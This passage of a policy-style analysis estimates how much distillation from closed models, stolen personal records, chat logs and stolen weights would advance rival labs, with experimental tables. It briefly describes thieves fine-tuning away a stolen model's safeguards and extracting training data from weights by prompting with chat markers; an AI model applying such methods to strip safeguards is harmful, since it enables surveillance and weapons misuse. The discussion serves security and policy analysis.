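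When a rival uses the teacher model to clean data or grade answers, the student doesn't imitate the teacher's writing. A student that learns from grades can learn to give answers the teacher couldn't have written, since checking work is often easier than producing it. Anthropic's disclosures suggest that Zhipu and DeepSeek used Claude in these ways. Published experiments mostly measure the effect of copying answers and traces, so there is much less evidence on how much cleaning and grading raise capability.

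### Copying probabilities and copying text

Distillation originally meant something more exact than training on answers. Suppose a text reads "The bridge collapsed because the", and the teacher gives a probability of 50% to "cables", 30% to "foundations" and 20% to all other tokens together. A developer that owns the teacher can train the student to match all of these numbers. The loss at that point in the text is then:

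loss = −Σ p(a) × ln q(a)

Here *p(a)* is the teacher's probability for token *a*, *q(a)* is the student's, and the sum runs over every token. An outsider sees only the token the teacher produced. If that token was "cables", the outsider's loss reduces to −ln q(cables). Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects that exact distillation is impossible through a commercial service, because the service doesn't reveal the full probabilities.

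An outsider who trains on a teacher model's text learns the same thing as they would from its full token probabilities, but with more noise. If the teacher picks tokens according to those probabilities, the outsider's loss, averaged over many samples, approaches the full-probability loss. The outsider therefore needs more text and pays for every token of it.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured distillation on the teacher's full probabilities, using teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation reached a given loss with less compute than ordinary pre-training, but only up to a compute threshold that rose with the student's size. With enough data and compute, ordinary training did at least as well. Distillation also wasn't worthwhile if the developer had to train a teacher just to make one student. A rival avoids that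 expense because another company has already paid to train the teacher. Distillation should therefore be most useful to a rival with little compute of its own.

Past a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student because its predictions were too hard for the student to match. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A rival training small models might therefore do better with a middling teacher than with the best one. But these experiments measured how well models predict web text, so they reveal little about whether copying improves a model's reasoning.

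### From ChatGPT's style to R1's maths

Early attempts at copying were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. In blind comparisons, human raters judged about 70% of the best models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy.

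Copying worked much better when it was limited to a narrow task. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers about facts found in Wikipedia, a model came close to ChatGPT on similar questions. Starting from a larger base model improved general ability more than adding conversations to the training data did.

Two years later the results looked very different. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used R1 to produce 800,000 samples, then fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen models on them without any reinforcement learning. They also tried reinforcement learning alone on the same 32-billion-parameter base. All scores below are percentages:

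| Model | AIME 2024 (maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's output | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's output | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 14B, trained on R1's output | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's output | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
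| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 itself | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek's experiment differed from the 2023 one in several ways. It used about 40 times as much text, assuming 8,000 tokens per sample, and much of that text was step-by-step reasoning. The Qwen base models were also far stronger, and Gudibande and colleagues had argued that the strength of the base model would matter most. The models trained on R1's answers did best in maths and coding, while the 2023 experiment tried to copy ChatGPT's abilities in general.

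The gains can be narrow. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME math exam but 16 points lower on GPQA, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge. Smaller students score lower on every test, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

The two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models are the nearest thing to a controlled test of distillation. One was trained with reinforcement learning alone, and the other was trained on R1's output. The second model closed 78% of the gap between the first and R1 on AIME, 66% on LiveCodeBench and 43% on GPQA. Distillation therefore beat reinforcement learning by a wide margin, at least with the reinforcement learning methods DeepSeek had at the time.

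However, the two models differed in training material and compute as well as in whether they had a teacher. Guo and colleagues also didn't apply reinforcement learning to the distilled model, though they expected it to help substantially. Because R1 was DeepSeek's own model, the distilled models could learn from its complete reasoning traces, which a rival copying a closed American model usually can't get.

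### When the teacher hides its reasoning

Experiments from 2026 suggest that hiding traces does reduce the value of copying. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, had two large open models each produce about 280,000 traces that led to correct answers. Other models then shortened the traces to between 9% and 21% of their length on average. Students trained on the full traces scored highest in every comparison. The table gives average scores for students trained with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes a small set of added weights, on traces from Qwen3.5-397B. Two different models did the shortening, so there are two scores for shortened traces:

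| Student | Full traces | Shortened traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.2% | 83.0% and 81.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | 62.0% and 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 52.8% | 50.6% and 50.0% | 39.0% |

Training on shortened traces gave the two larger student models roughly half the benefit of training on full ones. But the models that shortened the traces were instructed to keep the essential steps. A company that writes summaries for its customers may leave out much more.

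Training on incomplete reasoning can be worse than training on none. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model trained with the teacher's full reasoning completed 41.5% of its tasks on websites, one trained with no reasoning completed 33.6%, and one trained with each passage of reasoning cut off after 500 characters completed 31.0%. The last student probably did worst because it learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

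Commercial models usually provide an answer and perhaps a short summary of the reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on this kind of output from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. They also tried reconstructed traces, which a separate model writes as a substitute for the hidden ones, and the real traces of R1, which anyone can get for free:

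| What Qwen trained on | MATH-500 | JEEBench (maths and science) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Its answers and reconstructed traces | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
| R1's answers and full traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

Training on answers alone lowered the student model's scores, and adding summaries lowered them much further. Some scores were so low that the student had probably also stopped answering in the format the tests require. Training on reconstructed traces produced large gains on JEEBench but none in coding.

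The real traces seem to be replaceable. When Zhang and colleagues used R1 as the teacher, some students learned more from reconstructed traces than from R1's own, which contain dead ends and backtracking. *TraceForge* (2026) is likewise designed to produce reasoning that suits the student rather than to copy the teacher's exactly.

R1's row matters most for judging a theft. Qwen scored 4 points higher on MATH-500 after copying the closed GPT-5.4 mini than after copying the free R1, the same on JEEBench, and 4 points lower in coding. However, R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally capable, and Zhang and colleagues expect closed models to be more useful to copy when they are much stronger than any free model.

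### Learning from one's own attempts

A student model trained on a teacher model's text learns to continue what the teacher wrote. When it has to continue its own text, it makes mistakes the teacher wouldn't have made, and its training data contains few examples of how to recover from them. Reinforcement learning addresses this by training the student on its own attempts. According to Lambert, generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and another model can't generate them instead.

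Beren Millidge thinks that copied traces mainly give Chinese labs a starting point, and that the larger gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. His view is informed but not neutral, because his company, Zyphra, also trains on other models' output.

DeepSeek nearly matched R1's math performance without using worked examples. Before making R1, Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek's large base model with reinforcement learning alone. Its score on AIME, a math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, only 2 points below R1's. But the base model had learned from web pages that contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero still had some American help.

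A smaller experiment avoids part of that problem. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning model came out, so it can't have learned from a reasoning model's traces. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version.

Starting from copied traces can help a lot on hard tasks, where most attempts fail and the model learns nothing from them. If the traces raise the model's success rate from 0.1% to 2%, the rival needs only about a twentieth as many attempts per task for the same chance of a success. The traces would help much less on a task the model already solves 20% of the time, because 64 attempts are almost certain to include a success without them.

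A student model can also outperform its teacher. Some of the students that Busbridge and colleagues trained did so, and Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus. Lambert credits this largely to distillation from internal versions of Opus, which Anthropic could use before anyone else. But a rival has to wait for a release, collect the output and train on it, while the teacher's owner works on the next model. A rival that copies will therefore usually stay behind unless it adds enough improvements of its own.

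### How large is the saving?

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute a lab needs several-fold, but by less than a factor of ten. Part of the evidence is DeepSeek's experiment with distilled Qwen models. Matching those models' GPQA scores without distillation would take several times more pre-training compute, and matching their MATH scores would take orders of magnitude more. This gap is a reason not to rely on any one benchmark.

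OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Mini models do worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test recall of facts. OpenAI also had full access to the larger models, which a rival doesn't have.

By the conversion formula, a threefold to fivefold saving is equivalent to 5 to 8 months at *g* = 12, or 3 to 5 months at *g* = 50.

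A rival with a tenth of the frontier's compute would be expected to trail by 7 to 11 months, but the measured lag is only three to four. That implies something is multiplying the rival's effective compute by roughly 2.7 to 5.4. Distillation on the scale Epoch AI suggests could account for all of that, but other causes, such as the rival's own engineering, probably contribute too. Frontier labs also distil their own models, including unreleased ones, and an efficiency gain that both sides share doesn't narrow the gap.

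Using a closed teacher instead of a free one adds even less. In December 2026 the best free model was 93 days behind the best closed ones, so a student that exactly matched its teacher would gain about three months by switching from the best free teacher to the best closed one. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student closed 43% to 78% of the gap to R1 on the three harder tests. Applied to the 93 days, the same percentages would give a gain of 1.3 to 2.4 months.

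This assumes that results from one small model carry over to much larger ones, which may not be true. It also applies better to a single campaign than to years of access. Free models may have been trained on closed models' answers, so if every rival permanently lost access to closed models, the free ones would gradually fall further behind too.

### Four views of Chinese labs' dependence

In February, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's known use of Claude, about 150,000 exchanges, would have a negligible effect on its next model. Anthropic's later count for DeepSeek is 80 times as large, so that judgment doesn't account for all the use now known. Lambert thinks the benefits of distillation, or training on another model's answers, are very uneven. A lab with no training pipeline for a particular skill can gain a great deal by distilling a model that has it, but some models' answers unexpectedly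 make the model being trained worse. Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to post-training even at the labs that took far more than DeepSeek.

Lambert also sees access to American models as a way for labs short of chips to get more compute. That compute was probably a small part of the benefit. Suppose the five labs in Anthropic's September report received 4.7 trillion tokens, the high estimate, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token (Anthropic doesn't publish the real number). At two operations per parameter per token, generating them would take about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1. The saving in chip time would be larger than this comparison suggests, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does.

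The evidence better supports the claim that distillation makes each new model cheaper and quicker to build than the claim that Chinese companies couldn't make progress without it. American security agencies may mean the stronger claim when they call distillation the core of these companies' development. R1-Zero is evidence against that claim. Epoch AI also finds that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would be odd if copying had replaced their research.

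CNAS argues that technically skilled companies in a cutthroat market would be making a remarkable mistake if they ran such large campaigns for nothing. That is a good reason to think the gain exceeds the cost, but the cost may be quite low. Zhang and colleagues put the price of 10,000 GPT-5.4 mini responses at about $173. At that rate, the 190 million exchanges Anthropic counted would cost $3.3 million, or $33 million at ten times the price. The six largest Chinese labs reportedly spend $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, so a company might well pay a few million dollars for a modest improvement.

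Labs that copy another model's answers also risk penalties, on top of what they pay for the answers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes export restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, followed by full sanctions if the companies keep copying. Labs that continue despite such risks may value the answers at more than they pay for them.

CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts", which CNAS takes to mean distillation. The remark suggests that distillation worries some people in China, but it doesn't help measure how much the practice raises capability.

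### The experiment nobody has run

According to CNAS, researchers could measure the gain directly only by training a Chinese lab's model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. They don't have the lab's base model or its private training data, and the distilled data came from several American companies, each of which can see only its own share. Even if researchers had all of this, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result might also soon be out of date, since using a model to grade 10-million-token tasks may have a very different effect from using it to grade 10,000-token tasks.

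Comparing finished models doesn't show how much training on another model's answers helped. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on abstract puzzles. This could be because science and coding skills are easier to copy, or because Chinese labs care more about them.

The timing of progress is just as ambiguous. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American policy group SCSP, shows the gap between US and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025. SCSP acknowledges that such figures can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation. The largest known distillation campaigns also came later, in 2026, although earlier ones may have gone unreported.

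Researchers could still answer much of the question with a cheaper experiment. DeepSeek has published the weights of a large base model, so they would pay only for the training that follows pre-training. They could train one copy of that model without any outside answers, one on traces from the best free model, and one on the answers a closed American model gives its customers. If an American lab supplied its model's hidden traces, they could train a fourth copy on those. Every copy would then get the same amount of reinforcement learning, a step missing from DeepSeek's comparison, and take private tests that none of the teacher models had seen.

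The closed model's marginal value would be the difference in capability between the copy trained on its answers and the copy trained on the free model's traces. If that difference disappeared after reinforcement learning, Millidge would be right that copying mostly provides a starting point. If it grew, a small head start from a closed model would be worth more than the existing experiments suggest.

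## Do hacked personal records and customer chats improve frontier models?

Stolen personal records, such as names, debts and call logs, probably do almost nothing to improve a frontier model, though spy agencies have other uses for them. Emails, code histories and chatbot conversations are much closer to what labs train on. A rival with many users of its own would still probably gain only days or weeks from stealing them, unless they contained a stronger model's answers. That estimate is rough because it is based on prices and on what labs have chosen to collect.

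### Where the claim comes from

In February 2020 the US attorney general, William Barr, announced charges against four members of China's military for hacking the credit-reporting company Equifax. The hackers took the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of nearly 150 million Americans. In his speech, published as *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, he listed earlier thefts from Marriott hotels, the health insurer Anthem and the Office of Personnel Management, which holds federal employees' files. He said such thefts "can feed China's development of artificial intelligence tools" and help its spies choose targets.

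Barr gave no example of an AI tool built this way. According to a news report reposted by Brewminate, the FBI's deputy director said at the time that there was no sign anyone had used the Equifax data.

Three years later the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, went further, telling an audience at Davos that China had based its AI programme on huge amounts of stolen intellectual property and personal or otherwise sensitive data (Fortune, 2023). But intellectual property could include chip designs or training methods, so his statement could be true even if the personal data contributed nothing. By September 2026 the FBI had co-signed an advisory calling distillation the core of Chinese labs' development, which suggests that the Equifax files played little part.

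The claim came up again after Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, broke into dozens of telecommunications companies. Axios' *China's hacking machine wants your data and knows how to get it* (2025) lists "building AI models" among the uses of such data, but describes the hackers' aims as unclear. FBI cyber official Michael Machtinger was more careful, saying in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data 'in perpetuity' for later attempts* (2026) that the FBI doesn't know exactly what China intends to do with much of the data, but has no doubt that it could be used for surveillance.

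The fullest official reasoning is in the White House's *Executive Order 14117* (2024), which restricts sales of Americans' personal data to certain countries. The order argues partly that AI can find patterns across unrelated datasets and identify people whose government links no single dataset would reveal. It also claims that bulk data can "fuel the creation and refinement of AI", and that this AI would help a country exploit the same data. That sounds more like software for analysing personal records than a general-purpose model.

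*Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the Justice Department's rule implementing the order, took effect in April 2025. In its opening case for the rule, the department mostly argues that AI makes personal data more dangerous. It cites a 2020 intelligence assessment that China could use AI and personal data to choose people abroad to target with propaganda or censorship. It also quotes a counterintelligence strategy that mentions research and development benefits, but doesn't explain what those would be.

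One of the rule's examples, quoted in L&E Global's legal guide *USA*, involves training a chatbot. The American subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern, such as China, trains the chatbot on Americans' health records and then sells the parent company access to it. The concern is that the chatbot could repeat the records to the parent, whether or not training on them made it more capable.

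### What a model can learn from a table

If each stolen Equifax record takes 20 tokens, the records of 150 million people would come to 3 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of the 13 trillion that a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP needs. Most of the tokens in these records would teach the model very little.

For example, a model that hasn't seen a person's Social Security number can do little better than guess its last four digits, so its loss on each digit is about ln(10), or 2.3, however capable it is. It can lower that loss only by memorising the number, which doesn't help it predict anyone else's. In the Chinchilla formula, a table of these numbers has a very high irreducible loss, and a model quickly learns the little that is predictable.

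Call records would also teach a model little that it could use elsewhere. According to Insurance Journal (2024), they show whom a customer called, for how long and from where, but not what anyone said. From a few thousand rows, a model would learn the format and perhaps that people call their families in the evening. The rest is facts about particular people. An account of why a bridge collapsed is more useful, because a model has to learn something about loads and steel to predict the next sentence, and it can apply that to other problems.

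The tables are no better for post-training. Reinforcement learning needs a task and a way to check the result, and a list of payments contains neither. A developer could write a task about finding fraud in the list, but a program can generate fake payments with the fraud already marked.

Some of the stolen material contains natural language. Hackers allegedly took recordings of some calls in the telecommunications thefts, although officials told Cybersecurity Dive that the bulk records contained no audio or text. The OPM files include detailed backgrounds of more than 20 million people. Even if each file contained 5,000 tokens of prose, which is probably far too high an estimate, the total would be about 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the same training run, and all of it would cover much the same subject.

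Medical and genetic records are better candidates for training, because a developer could use them to build models that predict disease. But a specialised medical model wouldn't do much to improve the coding or general reasoning of a rival's models.

### "Data is the new oil"

The idea that a country with more data will have better AI was popular well before chatbots. Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote *AI Superpowers*, compared China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil. In 2020, *Messier than Oil*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), critiqued the idea as it applied to military AI.

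The main objection is that a given dataset is useful only for particular applications. Datasets aren't interchangeable like barrels of oil, so a million hotel bookings can't replace a million sonar recordings. CSET argued that the advantage goes to whoever first has cleaned, labelled, training-ready data for a specific application. A country could therefore collect far more data overall and still be behind on the application it cares about. CSET also expected commercial data to transfer poorly to military systems. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the critique, gives the example of a self-driving tank, which would learn nothing about shell-pocked ground from civilian traffic data.

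CSET's point about transfer now needs some qualification, because language models trained on general text have proved useful for a wide range of tasks that nobody had collected special data for. But general text is useful in this way because it covers many subjects and explains a lot, and a table of hotel bookings does neither. Most of the useful text is also public, so a state doesn't need to hack anyone to get it.

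Later military writing also emphasises specific data and how armies use it. In *From Data to Victory*, Goldman and Grossman (2026) argue that armed forces should compete on the whole process, from collecting data to getting working models into military systems, rather than simply rushing to deploy AI trained on ever larger datasets. Taddeo, Kot and Burling Nebe argue for using battlefield data to develop defence AI. Stealing battlefield data could help a rival build a better targeting system, even if it added nothing to a frontier model.

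### What stolen records are good for

Personal records are most useful for finding people. An intelligence service could match an OPM file with a hotel booking and a credit report, and learn that an official with a security clearance is deep in debt and will be in Singapore next week. A database can do the matching and an existing AI model can help search the results, so the service doesn't need to train a model on the records.

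Better AI makes old thefts more useful, because an agency can use it to search and combine records faster than its analysts could. Machtinger expects China to keep the telecommunications data indefinitely and add it to everything else it steals. So records taken in 2015 could do more harm in 2026 than they did at first, even though they haven't moved Chinese models closer to the frontier.

A state can also train specialised surveillance models, for example to recognise faces or flag unusual travel. *Mind the Gap* (2024) raises the related concern that personal information in commercial models' training data could help an adversary with surveillance and targeting. That is a reason to keep personal data out of those models, but it doesn't imply that the data makes them better at anything else.

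Even espionage doesn't always require theft. *Data-Broke*, a 2025 essay in American Affairs, argues that foreign governments can buy much of what they want from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. The Justice Department cites journalists who obtained 3.6 billion location points from a broker and used them to trace the movements of tens of thousands of military and national security officials. Theft adds more when brokers don't sell equivalent data, as with the OPM files.

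The Justice Department's rule targets this market. It covers identifiers, location, biometrics, genetic and related data, health and finances. It has no separate categories for source code, emails or chat logs, although a lab would find these records the most useful for training.

### Emails, code histories and chat logs

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug that charges some customers twice. The model edits two files, but a test fails. The programmer points out that refunds go through a different part of the program, and the model's next attempt passes. Unlike a call record, the log of this session contains a realistic request, a mistake, a correction and evidence that the final version worked.

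Emails and code histories are useful for similar reasons, since they show how people at work turn a vague request into a finished product. Meta valued such records enough to collect them from its own staff. *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (Landymore, 2026) describes a programme that reportedly captured keystrokes and screens so that Meta's models could learn how people do everyday computer tasks. Meta announced the programme in April and paused it in June, after a leak let any employee see colleagues' AI prompts and private conversations.

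Meta wanted its employees' work records even though it had an enormous number of users on Facebook and Instagram. This suggests that social media posts and casual chats are a poor substitute for work records. But Meta hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without the records, so its interest in them isn't evidence that they improved its models.

AI companies also receive a lot of their customers' work. In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, Dinneen and Vagle (2026) argue that labs could use business customers' prompts and files to make their models more capable and eventually compete with those customers. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether any lab does this, and that much of a business's knowledge may be tacit and therefore impossible to reconstruct from prompts.

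OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' content without permission. If they keep that promise, they reached the frontier without that content, and stealing it wouldn't give a rival the source of their lead. A thief isn't bound by the contract, though, so the rival could still gain something new by training on it. Some of this content is stored and could be stolen. Dinneen and Vagle point out that Anthropic doesn't offer Claude Fable 5 to organisations that require that none of their data be retained, a condition Anthropic attributes to safety work.

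Experiments suggest that chat logs help little. The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on shared ChatGPT conversations learned little besides style. But those models were small and the chats were from 2023, so the result may not apply to long coding sessions with a 2026 model. The evidence that coding sessions are useful is mostly that labs go to some trouble to get them.

### Buying and replaying transcripts

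Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found Chinese resellers offering access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. The resellers can charge so little partly because they use stolen credentials and partly because they sell customers' prompts and the answers as training data.

Some of these transcripts may be less useful than they appear, because resellers sometimes swap in a cheaper model without telling the customer. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports a German test in which a reseller's "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a set of medical questions, while Google's real model scored about 84%. A lab that bought transcripts from such a reseller would be training on the wrong model's answers.

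According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), the labs in Anthropic's September report bought transcripts from resellers, and also fed Claude conversations between their own models and their own users. Xiaomi replayed users' conversations and coding sessions. (For Chinese readers, Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026) led with the privacy problem, which is that Chinese users' data had ended up with an American company.)

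These labs replayed their own users' conversations through Claude to get better answers to requests they already had, which suggests they lacked good answers rather than requests. A lab short of requests would have needed them from another company's users.

### What would a rival with its own users gain?

The most useful part of a stolen chat log is the stronger model's answers. They help a rival about as much as answers it could collect itself, which is perhaps one to three months of progress for a large campaign. The users' requests are less useful to a company such as Alibaba or ByteDance, which already has a popular chatbot. A small lab with few users would gain more from them, since it may not know what people want a model to do.

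Coding sessions could be worth more than ordinary requests if the rival can turn them into practice tasks. Suppose a thief takes 10 million sessions, and 1% of them include enough of the software and its tests to be rebuilt as tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, buying the resulting 100,000 tasks would cost $20 million to $200 million. A rival that spends $2 billion a year on compute could use the savings to buy 1% to 10% more compute. By the conversion formula, that is worth between one day and two weeks at *g* = 12.

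The 1% is a guess, but the rival's compute budget would limit how much a higher figure helped. At 10%, the rival would have a million tasks, and training on all of them would cost $2.4 billion at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in compute per task, which is more than its compute budget.

The rival's own logs have one gap that may be hard to fill by spending money. People bring harder work to better models, so the leading lab's logs probably contain long professional tasks that the rival's users don't bother to try. The rival could learn from those logs what customers will want from its next model. The logs may be less useful for training its current model, because many of the tasks would be too hard for it.

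## What would stolen weights give a rival that data would not?

Stolen weights would give a rival a finished model, while stolen data is useful only after the rival trains a model on it. At first, weights bring a bigger gain than data could, because the rival immediately reaches the stolen model's level. That gain lasts only until the rival's own models catch up. For a rival four to seven months behind, stolen weights from a released model would probably stay useful for two to five months, and those from an unreleased model for longer.

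### What is in the file and what is missing

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, makes the best-known case for guarding weights. A lab needs compute, data and methods to produce weights, and whoever copies the file skips that work. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief also avoids the failed experiments and months of waiting.

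To run the model, the thief also needs chips and the architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together. The weights file reveals much of that plan. According to the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, it lists every block of weights with its size and usually a name. But one contributor recalled that getting Google's Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing it and a working but faulty version. The same contributor guessed that reconstructing an unfamiliar design might take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, a range too wide to be of much use. Several contributors expected a thief to get some of the code as well.

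Stolen weights don't include the software that spreads a large model across many chips and serves many users at once. They also don't include the tools that turn a model into an agent, such as a browser, a place to run code, and the instructions that tie them together. A rival that already makes its own models has versions of these, though they may not suit the stolen model as well.

The missing training recipe is a more serious gap. The weights don't show how the lab filtered its text, which practice tasks it used or what it tried and abandoned, so the rival can run this model without knowing how to make the next one. Banerjee notes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, though, that if the lab had trained the model on its internal documents, a thief might learn some of its methods by asking the model. A reader replied that labs probably don't put such documents in their training data.

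### What a rival could do besides run the model

A rival can often use a released model without stealing it. Chinese developers already use Claude through resellers, so stealing its weights would help them only with things a paying customer can't do.

The rival could fine-tune the stolen model on its own data or keep training it with reinforcement learning. It would start from a frontier model instead of a weaker one of its own, without having paid for pre-training.

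A rival could also remove the stolen model's safeguards by training it further, so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Banerjee expects thieves to do this for purposes such as mass surveillance or weapons development. But a rival can do the same with models that are free to download, so the theft adds only the difference in ability between those models and the stolen one. In hacking, the free models are about four to seven months behind frontier models.

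Stolen weights would also make it easier to copy the model's abilities into another model. The rival could see the probability of every possible next token and the full reasoning traces, and only its supply of chips would limit how much of this data it could collect. It could use the data to train a smaller model that is cheaper to run, or one built on a design its engineers already understand.

The largest possible gain comes from using the stolen model to do AI research. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes research five times as fast. In five months, a rival with that model would do 25 months of research. The fivefold speedup is hypothetical, and experiments would still need compute. A model that sped up research by 20% would save the rival only one month over the same period, or less if a free model could already do part of the work.

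Selling the model looks less promising. Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by offering it to the public, because the original developer has more chips and could respond by releasing something better. Another state might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee isn't sure they would be worth that much if free models were only a couple of months behind.

### How much of the training data is in the weights?

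A rival with the weights also has some of the lab's data, because models memorise part of what they train on. They can't memorise all of their pre-training text, which is far larger than the weights. The text for Olmo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute, takes up 22.4 terabytes, while the weights of its 13-billion-parameter version would fit in about 26 gigabytes. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that one may take up less than a gigabyte, while a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes.

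In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) showed that a model will reproduce some of this material with very little prompting. They gave Olmo 2 only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model made up a request and answered it. They did this a million times and compared the results with the real fine-tuning set, which is public.

The model rarely copied examples word for word, but it often produced close equivalents. In one case, it reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed the wrong answers in the multiple-choice list. A standard text comparison wouldn't count this as memorised. Barbero and colleagues found at least ten times as many matches when they compared meaning instead of spelling, though the exact rate is uncertain because they chose the cut-off for a match by hand. The model was more likely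 to reproduce an example if similar ones had appeared often or had also been in its earlier training.

They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one fine-tuned on the original set:

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
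| MATH (competition maths) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| IFE (following instructions) | 66.2% | 50.3% |
| Average of all eight tests | 50.9% | 49.7% |

The model trained on the extracted set did nearly as well overall and was weakest at following precise instructions. But this doesn't prove that the gain came from recovered data. A fine-tuned model wrote the examples, so training on them is also a form of distillation, and Google's Gemini had cleaned them up. The comparison also omits the model's scores before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much either set improved the model.

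The method worked for reinforcement learning too. Barbero and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 57,000 public maths problems, extracted new problems from it, and trained a fresh copy on 57,000 of those. The two models scored similarly on four maths tests. To set up the training for maths, a rival needs only questions and their answers. A professional task such as the banker's memo also needs its files, software and rubric, and the model may never have seen the rubric. A rival would probably recover the wording of such tasks but not a working environment.

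Customers of a closed model normally can't use this method, because the developer's software adds the markers. A thief with the weights would control the markers and could use the method freely.

Morris and colleagues tried to find a substitute for the missing data. They started with a base model and its fine-tuned version, so they knew in which direction fine-tuning had moved the weights. They took 10,000 Wikipedia passages, had the fine-tuned model label each one, and calculated how training on it would shift the base model. Then they picked 1,000 passages whose combined effect pointed most nearly the same way. Here is how accurately a small model sorted texts after training on each set:

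| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four news topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Fourteen encyclopaedia categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The selected passages closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on web pages, the method lowered perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data. The selected text was hardly more similar to the real data than random text was, so the method provides a useful substitute for the lab's files but does not recover them.

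The method also needs the weights from before fine-tuning, which a thief who stole only the finished model wouldn't have. Morris and colleagues tested it on fairly simple tasks, with fine-tuning sets of 10,000 short texts. A thief could probably get more from a frontier model by having it write answers than by searching for text like its training data.

### Does longer thinking make weights less valuable?

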